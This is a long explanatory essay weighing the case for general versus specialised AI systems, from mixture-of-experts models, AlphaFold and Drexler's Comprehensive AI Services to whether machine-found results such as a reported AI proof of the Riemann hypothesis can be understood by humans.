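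They have in mind mixture-of-experts models, now the dominant design for large language models. In an ordinary network, every parameter helps to process every token, which is a word or piece of a word. A mixture-of-experts model has layers that contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. For a token x, the router gives each expert a score, keeps the few experts with the highest scores and ignores the others. The layer's output is

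y = Σ g_i(x) · E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i, g_i(x) is the weight that the router gives it, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. According to Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, such models can use as little as 2–15% of their parameters on any one input. Goldfeder and colleagues take this design as an acknowledgement that one set of shared parameters cannot serve every task well.

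Three studies looked inside these models, and none found that the small networks called "experts" divide cleanly by field, with one handling medicine and another law. Lasy and colleagues studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, picking out for each expert the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose it. If an expert had a single subject, those features would all have related meanings. Instead they fell into about 11 separate groups on average, not far below the 17 or so that random assignment would give. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found tidier but very narrow roles, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that the same small group of experts handled most of the processing in every subject, while experts outside that group held specialised knowledge.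 The three teams disagree about what an expert does, and they mostly studied models far smaller than the leading ones.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, tested this more directly by deleting all but the experts that a standard model used most for a given subject, such as physics or history. The model's scores fell by about 10 percentage points with a quarter of the experts left, and by about 15 with an eighth left. The team then trained a second model, EMO, in which all the tokens in a document had to share a limited pool of experts. This made experts more likely to group by topic, and the same deletions lowered EMO's scores by only about 1 and 3 points.

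Developers can divide a model by field if they train it for that, but the division didn't make the complete model better. EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, against 42.4% for the standard model. On a set of mathematics problems, it scored 12.0% against 13.9%. The division did save memory, because someone who needs only physics can load a fraction of the model. Herbst and colleagues say efficiency is also the main reason for using mixture-of-experts designs. Since the developers train all the experts and the router together, the result is one general system in the sense used here. It supports Goldfeder and colleagues' argument only to the extent that a general system works better, for a given amount of computation, when most of it is unused on each input.

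### AlphaFold

People who expect specialised systems to win use AlphaFold as their main example. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports its results in CASP14, a blind test held in 2020 in which teams predicted protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

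The network's designers built a lot of biology and geometry into it. It compares a protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives, which carry clues about which parts of the protein touch. It also processes amino acids in threes, because if A is near B and B is near C, A cannot be far from C. Developers of a general chatbot would have had no reason to include these features.

AlphaFold is an impressive example of what a focused project can do. It was much better than its rivals in CASP14, but they also specialised in proteins. The contest could not show that a general system would have done worse than AlphaFold, because no general system was a serious competitor in 2020.

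Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's bitter lesson, although AlphaFold also seems to contradict it, since its designers used their knowledge of the field and succeeded. They distinguish the domain knowledge that developers need from the benefit a system gains by focusing on one domain. They expect developers to need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but they expect the system itself to still benefit from working only on proteins.

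Apple researchers tested the first half of that answer in *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). They replaced AlphaFold's specialised components with standard transformer blocks and trained them only on proteins. The scores below are averages on a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the real structure.

| Test | AlphaFold2 | SimpleFold |
|---|---|---|
| CAMEO22 | 0.863 | 0.837 |
| CASP14, the harder test | 0.845 | 0.720 |

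SimpleFold came close on the easier test but fell well short on the harder one, where scores rose steadily with model size, from 0.611 for the smallest version. Domain knowledge thus seems to matter less than AlphaFold's design suggests, though it still helped with difficult proteins. These results may overstate how well the general-purpose design works, because most of the roughly 9 million structures in SimpleFold's training data were predicted by earlier specialised systems, including AlphaFold. The experiment also didn't test whether focusing on one field helps. Testing that would require training the same network on the same protein data with and without material from other fields.

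Nobody has run that experiment at scale, but general models have begun to compete directly with specialised protein models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's latest general models equalled or beat specialised ones on most of the protein tasks it tested, including designing small proteins that attach to a given target. They remained clearly weak at predicting complete protein structures, which is AlphaFold's task, so Goldfeder and colleagues' example still holds.

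Other tests have also had mixed results. In laboratory experiments, about 11% of the structures that GPT-6.2 designed attached to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, a summary of a report in *Nature*. A specialised tool worked out the sequences for those designs, and Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says key stages still need specialised systems. Xinming Tu of the company Phylo found that Anthropic's latest Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than language models trained specifically on proteins. Some scientists suspect the general models are partly reproducing their training data.

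Specialists are improving too, as Goldfeder and colleagues predicted. In May, the research organisation Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, a structure predictor that builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Google DeepMind, however, has moved the other way. By July it had dispersed the AlphaFold team, and several of the team's scientists had joined projects based on Gemini, according to KultureGeek's *Google DeepMind démantèle l’équipe AlphaFold pour accélérer sur Gemini*. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research there, said that the strategy had evolved. AlphaFold's database stays open, and the staffing decision doesn't show that general models work better, but it is a notable bet from the company that built the standard example of a winning specialist.

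### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which would learn to outperform people at human tasks and to do useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how long a system takes to learn something new, which can be timed, because the list of possible skills is endless and could never be tested in full. They think the most likely route is for a system to learn a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and so lets the system plan. But they don't believe any single architecture will do everything.

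Speed of learning is an incomplete measure on its own. Suppose one system gets 90% of scans right after 100 examples and never improves, while another needs 1,000 examples to reach 90% but gets to 99% after 10,000. The first learns faster, but a hospital would want the second. The requirement to exceed humans sets a target only for tasks that people can do, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open who decides which tasks beyond human ability are useful. They also don't specify whether to measure speed in hours, examples or computing power, although a system could be fast by one measure and slow by another.

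The larger difficulty is that a system able to learn any useful task sounds very much like a general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general" here for the same reason they reject it for people, so the disagreement is mostly about the word. The forecast depends largely on whether a system keeps its old skills as it learns new ones. If it does, the AI that folds proteins may end up folding laundry as well. If it doesn't, developers will have a separate specialist for each task, as with AlphaZero's three games. The slogan about proteins and laundry suggests that Goldfeder and colleagues expect separate systems, but their definition allows both.

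## The case that general capability will come from many specialised parts

Some people expect a collection of specialised AI systems to become generally capable before any single system does, or instead of one. One system might predict protein structures and another do laundry, but a customer could get both jobs done through a service that sends each request to the right system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest version of this view, which it calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

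### Services that build services

A service in this model is an AI system that does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time, according to the AI researcher Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*. A service can know a great deal about the world and still do only one job. Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator might need to know a lot of history, chemistry and engineering, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

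Drexler distinguishes learning from competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he is good at his work. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, he could still solve hard problems in his field. Learning and competence normally go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a model and then releasing it as a fixed product. A self-driving car company can collect data from millions of miles of driving a day across its fleet, train on it centrally, and send every car the same update, so no car has to learn by itself.

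Drexler expects AI progress to come from automated research and development. If AI can gradually take over all human tasks, it can take over the tasks that make up AI research, and each advance then speeds up the next. The systems doing this work build other systems and don't have to modify themselves, unlike the single agent in many accounts of superintelligence, which keeps rewriting itself to become smarter.

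Suppose a vineyard wants software that spots mildew in drone photographs, and none exists. One AI service works out what the vineyard needs and asks about anything unclear. Others propose a design, train a model and test it. The finished detector contains none of these services. Another service monitors it and collects complaints for the next version.

Some customers may want an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, and the development services can build one. But Drexler treats agents as one product among many, and he argues that a self-improving general agent would offer buyers little that they couldn't already get from services.

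### Why the whole counts as general

No single service has to be general in this model. Drexler still calls the whole a general intelligence, because he thinks general intelligence is an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, which the services have together. He describes this ability as "not itself a thing or an agent, but a pool of functionality". He intends the "comprehensive" in CAIS to mean the same as the "general" in AGI.

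In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler pictures the possible tasks as a floor and AI services as tiles. A broad service is a large tile, a narrow one is a small tile, and a gap is a task that no service can do yet. A request that falls into a gap goes to a service that develops other services. That service covers a much larger area, but it is slow the first time because it has to train a new one.

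To match requests with services, Drexler suggests describing both as vectors, or lists of numbers, and choosing the service whose vector points in the most similar direction. A common measure for a task t and a service s is

similarity = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Suppose three numbers represent how much a job or service involves law, language and images. Translating a contract might be (3, 4, 0), and a legal translation service (4, 3, 0). Their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A service that finds tumours on scans might be (0, 0, 5), and its similarity to the contract job is 0. Real systems learn their own vectors, which often have hundreds of numbers. Alibaba already uses this kind of matching to recommend products, with billions of items and customers.

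Matching is probably the easier part. The claim that the whole is general is nearly true by definition, since Drexler counts building any missing service as a service. He also needs the development service to work without being a general system itself. A service that can find out what a vineyard, a court or an orchestra needs, and design something suitable for each, must know about many unrelated fields. Drexler would divide that job among narrower services too, but his critics doubt that this would work.

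### Whether bounded services can compete

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, agrees with part of it. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), he expects services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly all of those jobs. He is less convinced about what happens afterwards. He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine well enough to compete with a single agent.

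His first example is writing the critique itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and then pass them to another that writes essays. He accepts that an advanced system might have modules but doubts that humans could design the best ones. A system whose parts must each do a task that people can name and understand will probably perform worse than one that learned its own internal divisions.

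Ngo also argues that if many services need the same mental skills, merging them would be more efficient. If the merged system could also learn new tasks quickly, it would be the general agent that Drexler thinks nobody needs. Something also has to combine the services when a new kind of problem arises. Whatever does this would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, which makes it hard to describe as a bounded service.

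Shah draws a similar lesson from deep learning, where systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, overtook systems with separately designed parts. He expects services to arrive first because structured approaches need less computing power, but he thinks a single agent would do better at most tasks once someone could build one.

Drexler argues that the most capable organisations already divide their work. A chemical company needs organic chemistry and financial management, but it would gain little from merging the daily work of its chemists and its accountants. A single network that did both jobs would still have to divide the work internally, where nobody could see the division.

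This answer works well for the chemical company but less well for Ngo's essay. Dividing a job causes few problems when its parts exchange little information, but many when every part depends on the others. Language turned out to be more like the essay, which helps explain why single models displaced so much separate language software. In a later comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 208*, Ngo repeated that he expects unified AGIs without separate modules.

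Newer work has not settled the dispute. *Position* (2026) argues that systems of cooperating agents are a likely route to AGI, but acknowledges that nobody has proved them better overall than a single model. It also points out that no single model leads on every benchmark. This supports sending each question to whichever model handles it best, but those models could all be general.

*Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a more direct test, a simulated market in which AI agents compete in auctions to work on financial questions. The researchers gave one agent all four available tools, for searching company filings, searching the web, reading web pages and retrieving information, but more specialised agents continued to win auctions. The researchers attribute this to the four-tool agent's instructions, which became broad and cautious because they had to cover every part of the job. The experiment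 varied the agents' tools and instructions, so it doesn't show whether a separately trained specialist would beat a general model.

### When services share a trained base

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. He pictured specialised systems providing specialised services. Then developers built foundation models, and one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Developers could adapt an existing model for a specialised task instead of training a new one from scratch.

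Critics saw this as a large gap in the model, partly because it affects how fast automation might spread. If every task needed its own expensive system, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and take a long time to reach the rest. But if most of the cost goes into a base that serves nearly all tasks, many could become cheap to automate at about the same time. A shared base also affects who controls the services. Few companies can afford to train the best base models, so thousands of different services might depend on a handful of suppliers.

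By 2023 Drexler conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that putting every ability into one agent would add needless complexity. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them even if services made them less valuable. But he thought language models supported his view too, because a general model is easy to turn into a specialist, and companies do so to get better, cheaper or more reliable results in one job. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits him in Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) with foreseeing that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services. The prediction seems about half right, since so many of today's services run on a few general models.

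A shared base also weakens the case for a single general system by removing most of that system's cost advantage. In the earlier calculation, 100 specialists tuned from one base cost no more than a single general system. The choice then depends on factors such as how well each option performs, what it costs to run and how much is lost when one specialist hands work to another.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that running costs favour specialised models. They say the best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers will put more effort into directing work among them. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents rather than a single machine. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts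 the figures, a fourth runs the calculations, and the planner then writes the summary.

Tomašev and colleagues add that such agents may be copies of one base model, which makes the forecast harder to classify. If the four agents are the same trained model with different instructions and tools, one general system is doing the work, and dividing it among agents is a way of organising it. If developers trained each agent for its own job, the agents are specialists, even if all four began from the same base. Tomašev and colleagues also assumed that no individual model came close to covering the full range of human abilities. That assumption is harder to accept now than it was in 2025, because single models now do well in so many fields.

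Groups of AI systems might still matter after single systems become general. Genewein and colleagues suggest that many AGI agents could form fully automated corporations able to solve problems too large for any one agent, much as a research institute can do more than its most versatile member. People would then use many agents because the problems are large, and the agents could be general or specialised.

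There are also practical reasons to keep systems apart. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) favours a coordinating model that sends work to specialists, partly because developers could add an expert in customs rules without retraining everything else. It describes a hospital's agent, an insurer's agent and an agent on the patient's phone using shared technical standards to arrange an appointment together. No single company would have to own the whole process. The hospital and the insurer might want separate systems even if one model could do both jobs, because they have different interests and hold different private data.

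### Human expertise as an archipelago

The philosopher Daniel Kilov argues in *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) that an assembly of specialists should count as intelligent. He is replying to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who hold that real intelligence does "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law, a single idea that explains gravity, electric forces and how sound fades with distance. They contrast it with a vast collection of calculators, each good at one thing. Kilov thinks human experts are mostly like the collection of calculators.

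He begins with how badly people use analogies. Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked people how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also harm healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army into small groups and sending them along different roads. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 found the solution when nobody told them the story was relevant. In another, everyone solved the problem when the researchers told them to use the story.

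Expertise transfers poorly too. Radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Previous experience with a surgical simulator predicted how well surgeons did on it, but their years of practice didn't. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to arbitrary rule changes, and expert accountants had more trouble applying a new tax law. Kilov concludes that experts look flexible because they have learned a huge number of particular cases. If that counts as intelligence in people, he argues, millions of specialised modules could together count as a general intelligence, which he calls an "archipelago of experts".

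This is good evidence against the idea that experts mainly apply a few deep principles, but weaker evidence that people lack general intelligence. A surgeon who does badly on an unfamiliar simulator can also drive, cook, read a lease and learn to use the simulator. The tumour experiment is mixed evidence too, because people could use the analogy once someone pointed it out. An archipelago would need something to make that connection, and Kilov describes the links between its islands as tenuous.

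His argument is also mainly about what should be called intelligence, and it doesn't predict which kind of system companies will build. Kilov says that current language models already work as large collections of specialised patterns. He may be right, but each model is still one trained system that covers many fields.

### Why a team might beat one excellent system

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, University of Pennsylvania philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) give a different reason to expect many systems. They argue that major discoveries will come from groups of AI agents that think differently from one another, because such groups search more widely and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. For example, researchers largely abandoned the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, partly because of one influential study in the 1950s, but a few dissenters kept it alive until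 better evidence arrived in the 1980s. A group can also let some members take risks while others check carefully, which is hard for one researcher to do at once.

They rely partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that under certain conditions a diverse group of problem-solvers beats a group of the best individuals. Suppose, for example, that six designs in a row score 2, 5, 3, 1, 7 and 9, and two programs start from the first design. Program A can compare its current design with the next two in the row, while Program B can compare it only with the one three places ahead. Each moves only if it finds a higher score.

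Working alone, A moves to the design scoring 5 and gets stuck, because the next two score 3 and 1. B never leaves the first design, because the one three places ahead scores only 1. Working together, A reaches 5, B jumps from there to 7, and A takes the last step to 9. Adding a second copy of A instead of B would not have helped, even though A is the better program.

But a single program that could look one, two or three places ahead would also reach 9. The example favours a team only if no available system has all the useful methods. Singer and Garzino Demo think this will remain true for hard problems because even an advanced model will have blind spots that a differently trained model may not share. That is plausible, but how much it matters depends on how good the best single system becomes.

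Singer and Garzino Demo don't count a mixture-of-experts model as a diverse team, because developers train its internal experts together towards one objective. Nor do they count a model that criticises its own work, since it will have the same gaps in knowledge in both roles. Yet they accept two kinds of diversity that use only one model: making its answers more random, and telling copies of it to reason as, say, an economist or a political theorist. These copies would also share the same gaps. Their argument is strongest for their third kind of diversity, in which the models differ in their training data or basic design.

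Even then, the members of the team don't have to be specialised. Three general systems from different companies could each cover every field and still bring different methods to a problem. The argument supports having many systems, but it doesn't show that they need to be narrow.

### Specialisation as a choice

Some people favour specialised systems because they think general ones would be too dangerous, regardless of which work better. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) argues that society should not build AGI or superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He is most worried about systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high capability. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he recommends "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three or stays under strict human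 control. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is very capable but narrow, and a small language model is general but not very capable.

Aguirre would also allow people to combine tools into larger systems. No component would come close to AGI, and only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable. He admits that this may take more engineering than training one huge network, so he wants legal limits on computing power to make combining tools the practical choice. Developers under such a limit might use half their computation to train a general base and half to train it for a narrower range of tasks. He accepts that some benefits, including new medical treatments, would come more slowly.

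The form of advanced AI is therefore partly a political decision, though a hard one to enforce. Aguirre notes that pushing hard on capability, generality or autonomy tends to increase the other two. A country or company that ignored the limits might also gain an advantage, especially if Ngo is right that unified agents perform better. Drexler hoped to avoid this conflict because he thought services were both the safer option and where the industry was already heading. He still expected someone to build general agents unless others actively prevented it. His recent restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), keeps the central idea that "intelligence is a resource, not an entity" and that people can direct it through structured workflows.

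Drexler and Aguirre both expect a system made of separate parts to be easier to supervise. Drexler argues that people can limit what information a component receives and test it separately, even when nobody understands how it works. Aguirre wants the parts to communicate in ways that humans can understand, even if that makes them less efficient. These measures would help people follow how work moves through the system, but not necessarily the work itself. A supervisor might see one service propose a molecule and another report that it passed every test, and still not know why the molecule works.

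## Whether machine solutions could be beyond human understanding

A supervisor who can't see why a molecule works may only lack training in chemistry, and after a few years of study she might follow the explanation as well as chemists do. Some researchers expect a more serious problem, that advanced AI will find solutions nobody could understand, however long they studied. Others think people can understand anything that has an explanation, given enough time and the right tools.

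### Explanations that are too large or too simple

Yampolskiy (2019) makes the most direct argument for a limit on human understanding in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that a completely accurate explanation of some AI decisions will be too large or complex for anyone to grasp, and that any explanation people can grasp will leave out too much to be accurate.

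His example is a bank whose neural network uses 100 facts about each applicant to decide who gets a loan. A list of all 100 facts and all the network's parameters would be accurate but useless. The bank could name the two most important facts instead, which anyone would understand. But the other 98 also counted, and the network might have decided differently without them.

Yampolskiy supports this with an argument about compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model but keep everything relevant to the decision. He therefore compares explaining to lossless compression, which shortens a file in a way that lets a computer recover the original exactly. No method can do this for every file. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits, but the number of shorter strings is only

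1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−1) = 2^N − 1

so at least one string has no shorter string to stand for it. Most strings barely shrink at all. Among strings of 20 digits, fewer than one in 500 could lose ten digits or more. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions will have no short explanation. An AI system could stick to decisions that it can explain, but it would then sometimes have to pass over the best one.

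He also predicts that people won't understand any concept that requires an IQ above about 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. This argument is weaker because IQ scores rank people against one another and don't measure how hard an idea is.

### When a short explanation exists

The compression argument proves that some possible decisions have no short explanation, but it doesn't prove that any of them are useful solutions. The no-free-lunch theorem has the same weakness, because most rules that people care about have patterns, unlike most possible rules.

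Suppose the bank's network gives each of the 100 facts a mark from 0 to 1, counts income ten times, existing debts eight times and everything else once, and approves anyone who scores more than 58 out of 116. Income and debts contribute at most 18 points, so an explanation that mentioned only those two would be badly wrong. But the first sentence of this paragraph describes the whole rule exactly, and anyone can follow it. Now suppose the network also makes a separate adjustment for each of the 4,950 pairs of facts, and the adjustments have no pattern. An exact description would then need thousands of unrelated numbers. Yampolskiy's argument holds for this second network but fails for the simple points system.

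*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) puts this more precisely using K, the term in Legg and Hutter's formula that measures the length of the shortest program for describing something. It proves that any explanation with a lower K than the model must be wrong somewhere. This seems to favour Yampolskiy, but K depends on what the model does and not on how many parameters it has, so a huge network may have a low K if it does something simple.

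Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes a small network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. When they examined its internal workings, they found that it had learned to turn addition into rotation rather than memorising the answers. On the clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full circle plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

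This explanation leaves out the exact values of the network's parameters, so it wouldn't meet Yampolskiy's standard of complete accuracy. People can still learn from it why the method works and what kind of problem it would get wrong, which is all they need to follow a solution. But Park points out that the researchers recognised the method only because they already knew Fourier analysis. A short explanation that an expert understands can therefore be meaningless to a generalist.

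Chess endgame tables may be a case where no short explanation exists. Computers built them by working through every possible position with a few pieces left, and some of the wins take 50 moves. Players can't find a principle behind many of these moves. Each may be best only because every alternative turns out worse, in which case a superintelligence would have no deeper reason to give either. But failing to find a short explanation doesn't prove that none exists, because no program can compute the length of the shortest description (the Kolmogorov complexity, K) in every case.

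### How far the Riemann proof has shrunk

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good test because mathematicians started trying to shorten it as soon as Alpöge released it. He said that the code "is full of garbage" and that he expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, 2026). Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from about 17 million lines to about 76,000 (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). So more than 99% of the original length had nothing to do with how hard the proof is to understand. The short version is still computer code, though, and *Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) notes that it isn't easy to understand either.

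The main line of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis has become much clearer than its details. In its usual form, the hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) summarises the proof in three steps. First, an estimate from number theory limits how large certain sums over the primes can get. Second, any zero on one side of the line would make those sums exceed the limit. Third, a symmetry of the function rules out zeros on the other side.

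Nearly all the difficulty is in the estimate. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has written a 265-page guide that still relies on 13 statements it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a short derivation of the main line of the argument, but not of the key arithmetic bound.

Whether people count as understanding the proof therefore depends on how much of it they have to understand. A number theorist can now see why the estimate would settle the question without seeing why the estimate is true. She could say that the proof would fail if the estimate were false, but perhaps not whether the same method would work for a related function. Two weeks is far too short to conclude that the estimate has no simpler explanation.

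Better writing may help people understand machine solutions. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) says that current AI tools have a mixed record at explaining proofs and predicts that they will improve considerably. It also warns that AI could polish a proof so much that it becomes "easy to read and hard to learn from". Some of the difficulty in a proof makes a reader think, and a reader who skips it may feel that they have understood the proof when they have not.

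### Ants and anteater farms

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, worries less about the length of explanations than about whether people have the concepts to understand them. No human can give an example of an idea that no human could have, so he imagines people who serve ants and asks how much the ants could understand.

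In one of his stories, people feel great satisfaction when they kill an anteater that threatens an ant colony, so they build enormous anteater farms and release the animals next to the ants to have more anteaters to kill. The ants couldn't have predicted this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards because they have no concept of a farm.

In another story, people are only allowed to give the ants information. They can tell the ants where to find food and where predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless against a fungus. In a third, people are allowed to act, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies die.

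The fungus stories give good reason to think that people could lose a great deal by limiting AI to what they understand. They don't show that AI will ever be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, which Conitzer assumes for the sake of argument. People regularly learn concepts that their grandparents didn't have, whereas no amount of teaching could get an ant to understand what a farm is.

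Conitzer also considers a smaller gap, in which a very talented person might almost reach the AI's level in one subject after a lifetime of study with AI help, or people might do so over several generations. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions. But he suspects that something important lies beyond even this level. Humans appeared recently, so he thinks it unlikely that they are already close to the highest possible intelligence, and he points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics after a century. However, physicists can use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, and they know that it doesn't yet fit with the theory of gravity. They can follow a theory, in the sense used here, even if it never feels natural to them.

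### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any such gap is possible, because he thinks people can explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch argues that if the obstacle is speed or memory, people can overcome it with computers, just as they have long used pencil and paper. If no such aid could help, he argues, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers close to believing in the supernatural.

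In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) rejects the idea that people could be like insects to AI. He argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can imitate any other. Human brains can therefore think anything that an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and he expects technology to remove both limitations.

Hassabis used a similar argument to defend general intelligence, and it has a similar gap, because carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it. One reader quoted in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* says that with an endless notebook he could work out an enormous calculation by rote without knowing what the result meant. Another says that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of formal logic without knowing why he was doing it.

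Deutsch distinguishes being a universal computer from being a universal explainer. He thinks people also have a special ability to create explanations, but he admits that there is little explanation of that ability itself. The fact that brains are universal computers therefore doesn't prove that people are universal explainers. His reply to Rees also leaves out the possibility that something could have an ordinary, non-supernatural explanation that is too long for any human to take in.

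### In principle and within a lifetime

Yampolskiy allows that people might, in theory, understand everything with infinite time. He and Deutsch therefore disagree more about what matters in practice than about what is possible in principle. The table shows how long it would take to read the Riemann proof at ten seconds a line for eight hours a day, without stopping to think.

| Version | Lines of code | Reading time |
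|---|---|---|
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 26 days |
| Edition written for readability | 300,000 | 104 days |
| Alpöge's original | 17 million | 16 years |
| An imaginary proof 1,000 times longer | 17 billion | 16,000 years |

If nobody could shorten the imaginary proof, no unaided person would ever finish reading it. Deutsch could reply that someone with a faster brain could, since his argument allows for technology that speeds up human thought. Conitzer explicitly assumes that brains stay roughly as they are, so both could be right. Conitzer's assumption fits a generalist human who has to judge an AI's work this decade.

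### One person or a community

A group can often follow something that none of its members could follow alone. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, which is quite different from geometry. The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and rewrote it for human readers. Park takes this as evidence that understanding belongs to a trained community, which people must maintain by training new members.

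The philosopher Elijah Millgram is more pessimistic about communities of experts. In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), he argues that specialists already can't assess one another's work. Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, illustrates Millgram's point with a decision about shielding for a nuclear reactor. The premises come from particle physics, chemists draw inferences from them, and nuclear engineers reach the conclusion. No one person can judge every step. Someone may also know a fact that would undermine the whole argument but not realise that anyone is relying on its being false.

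The difficulty goes beyond unfamiliar vocabulary. Millgram calls specialists in different fields "logical aliens" because they disagree about what makes an argument good. Crooked Timber's *The Great Endarkenment and the Cognitive Division of Labor, Part I* (2023) adds that the problem also arises within a single discipline.

Millgram (2018), in *Are you Serious?*, doubts that experts' explanations are enough for outsiders to judge their arguments. When he presents a philosophical argument to bright students, they can produce objections for as long as he lets them. But it takes years of experience to know which objections are serious, so the students can't tell whether the argument is any good. Nguyen, to whom Millgram was responding, had suggested that outsiders can often judge a field by its results, such as how rarely planes crash. Those results give people a reason to trust aeronautical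 engineers but don't help them understand the engineering.

Millgram also thinks that people can master one specialism after another, though Heather Douglas, in *Resisting the Great Endarkenment*, doubts that most people ever do. Millgram's view is compatible with Deutsch's, because a determined person may be able to learn any field even though nobody lives long enough to learn them all.

AI could make this familiar problem worse. When a chemist relies on a physicist, the physicist understands the physics, but some steps of the Riemann proof had no human expert when Alpöge released it. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, concede that mathematicians usually trust one another about work outside their own areas, but they think a proof is special because any mathematician could, in principle, check it alone. They also want proofs to contain ideas that people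 can understand and share.

### Discoveries that nobody can use

In *The Legibility Problem*, published by Asimov Press, the computational biologist Matthew Carter predicts the same difficulty across science. He expects AI systems to develop concepts that don't match human ones and share results in forms designed for other AI systems. Valuable discoveries could then be "effectively stranded" among more results than any human institution could sort through. Carter argues that people can't use a discovery they can't interpret, and he wants researchers to build software that translates AI science for human scientists.

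Carter's own example suggests that people can use a discovery without understanding it very well. Doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for decades without fully knowing how it works. Carter points out that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, so doctors at least knew what it was for. But an AI system could also tell doctors what a drug is for when it gives them the recipe, and a clinical trial could then test whether the drug works. Carter's worry about volume is harder to answer, because if AI systems proposed a million drugs, doctors could test only a few and would need some understanding to choose well.

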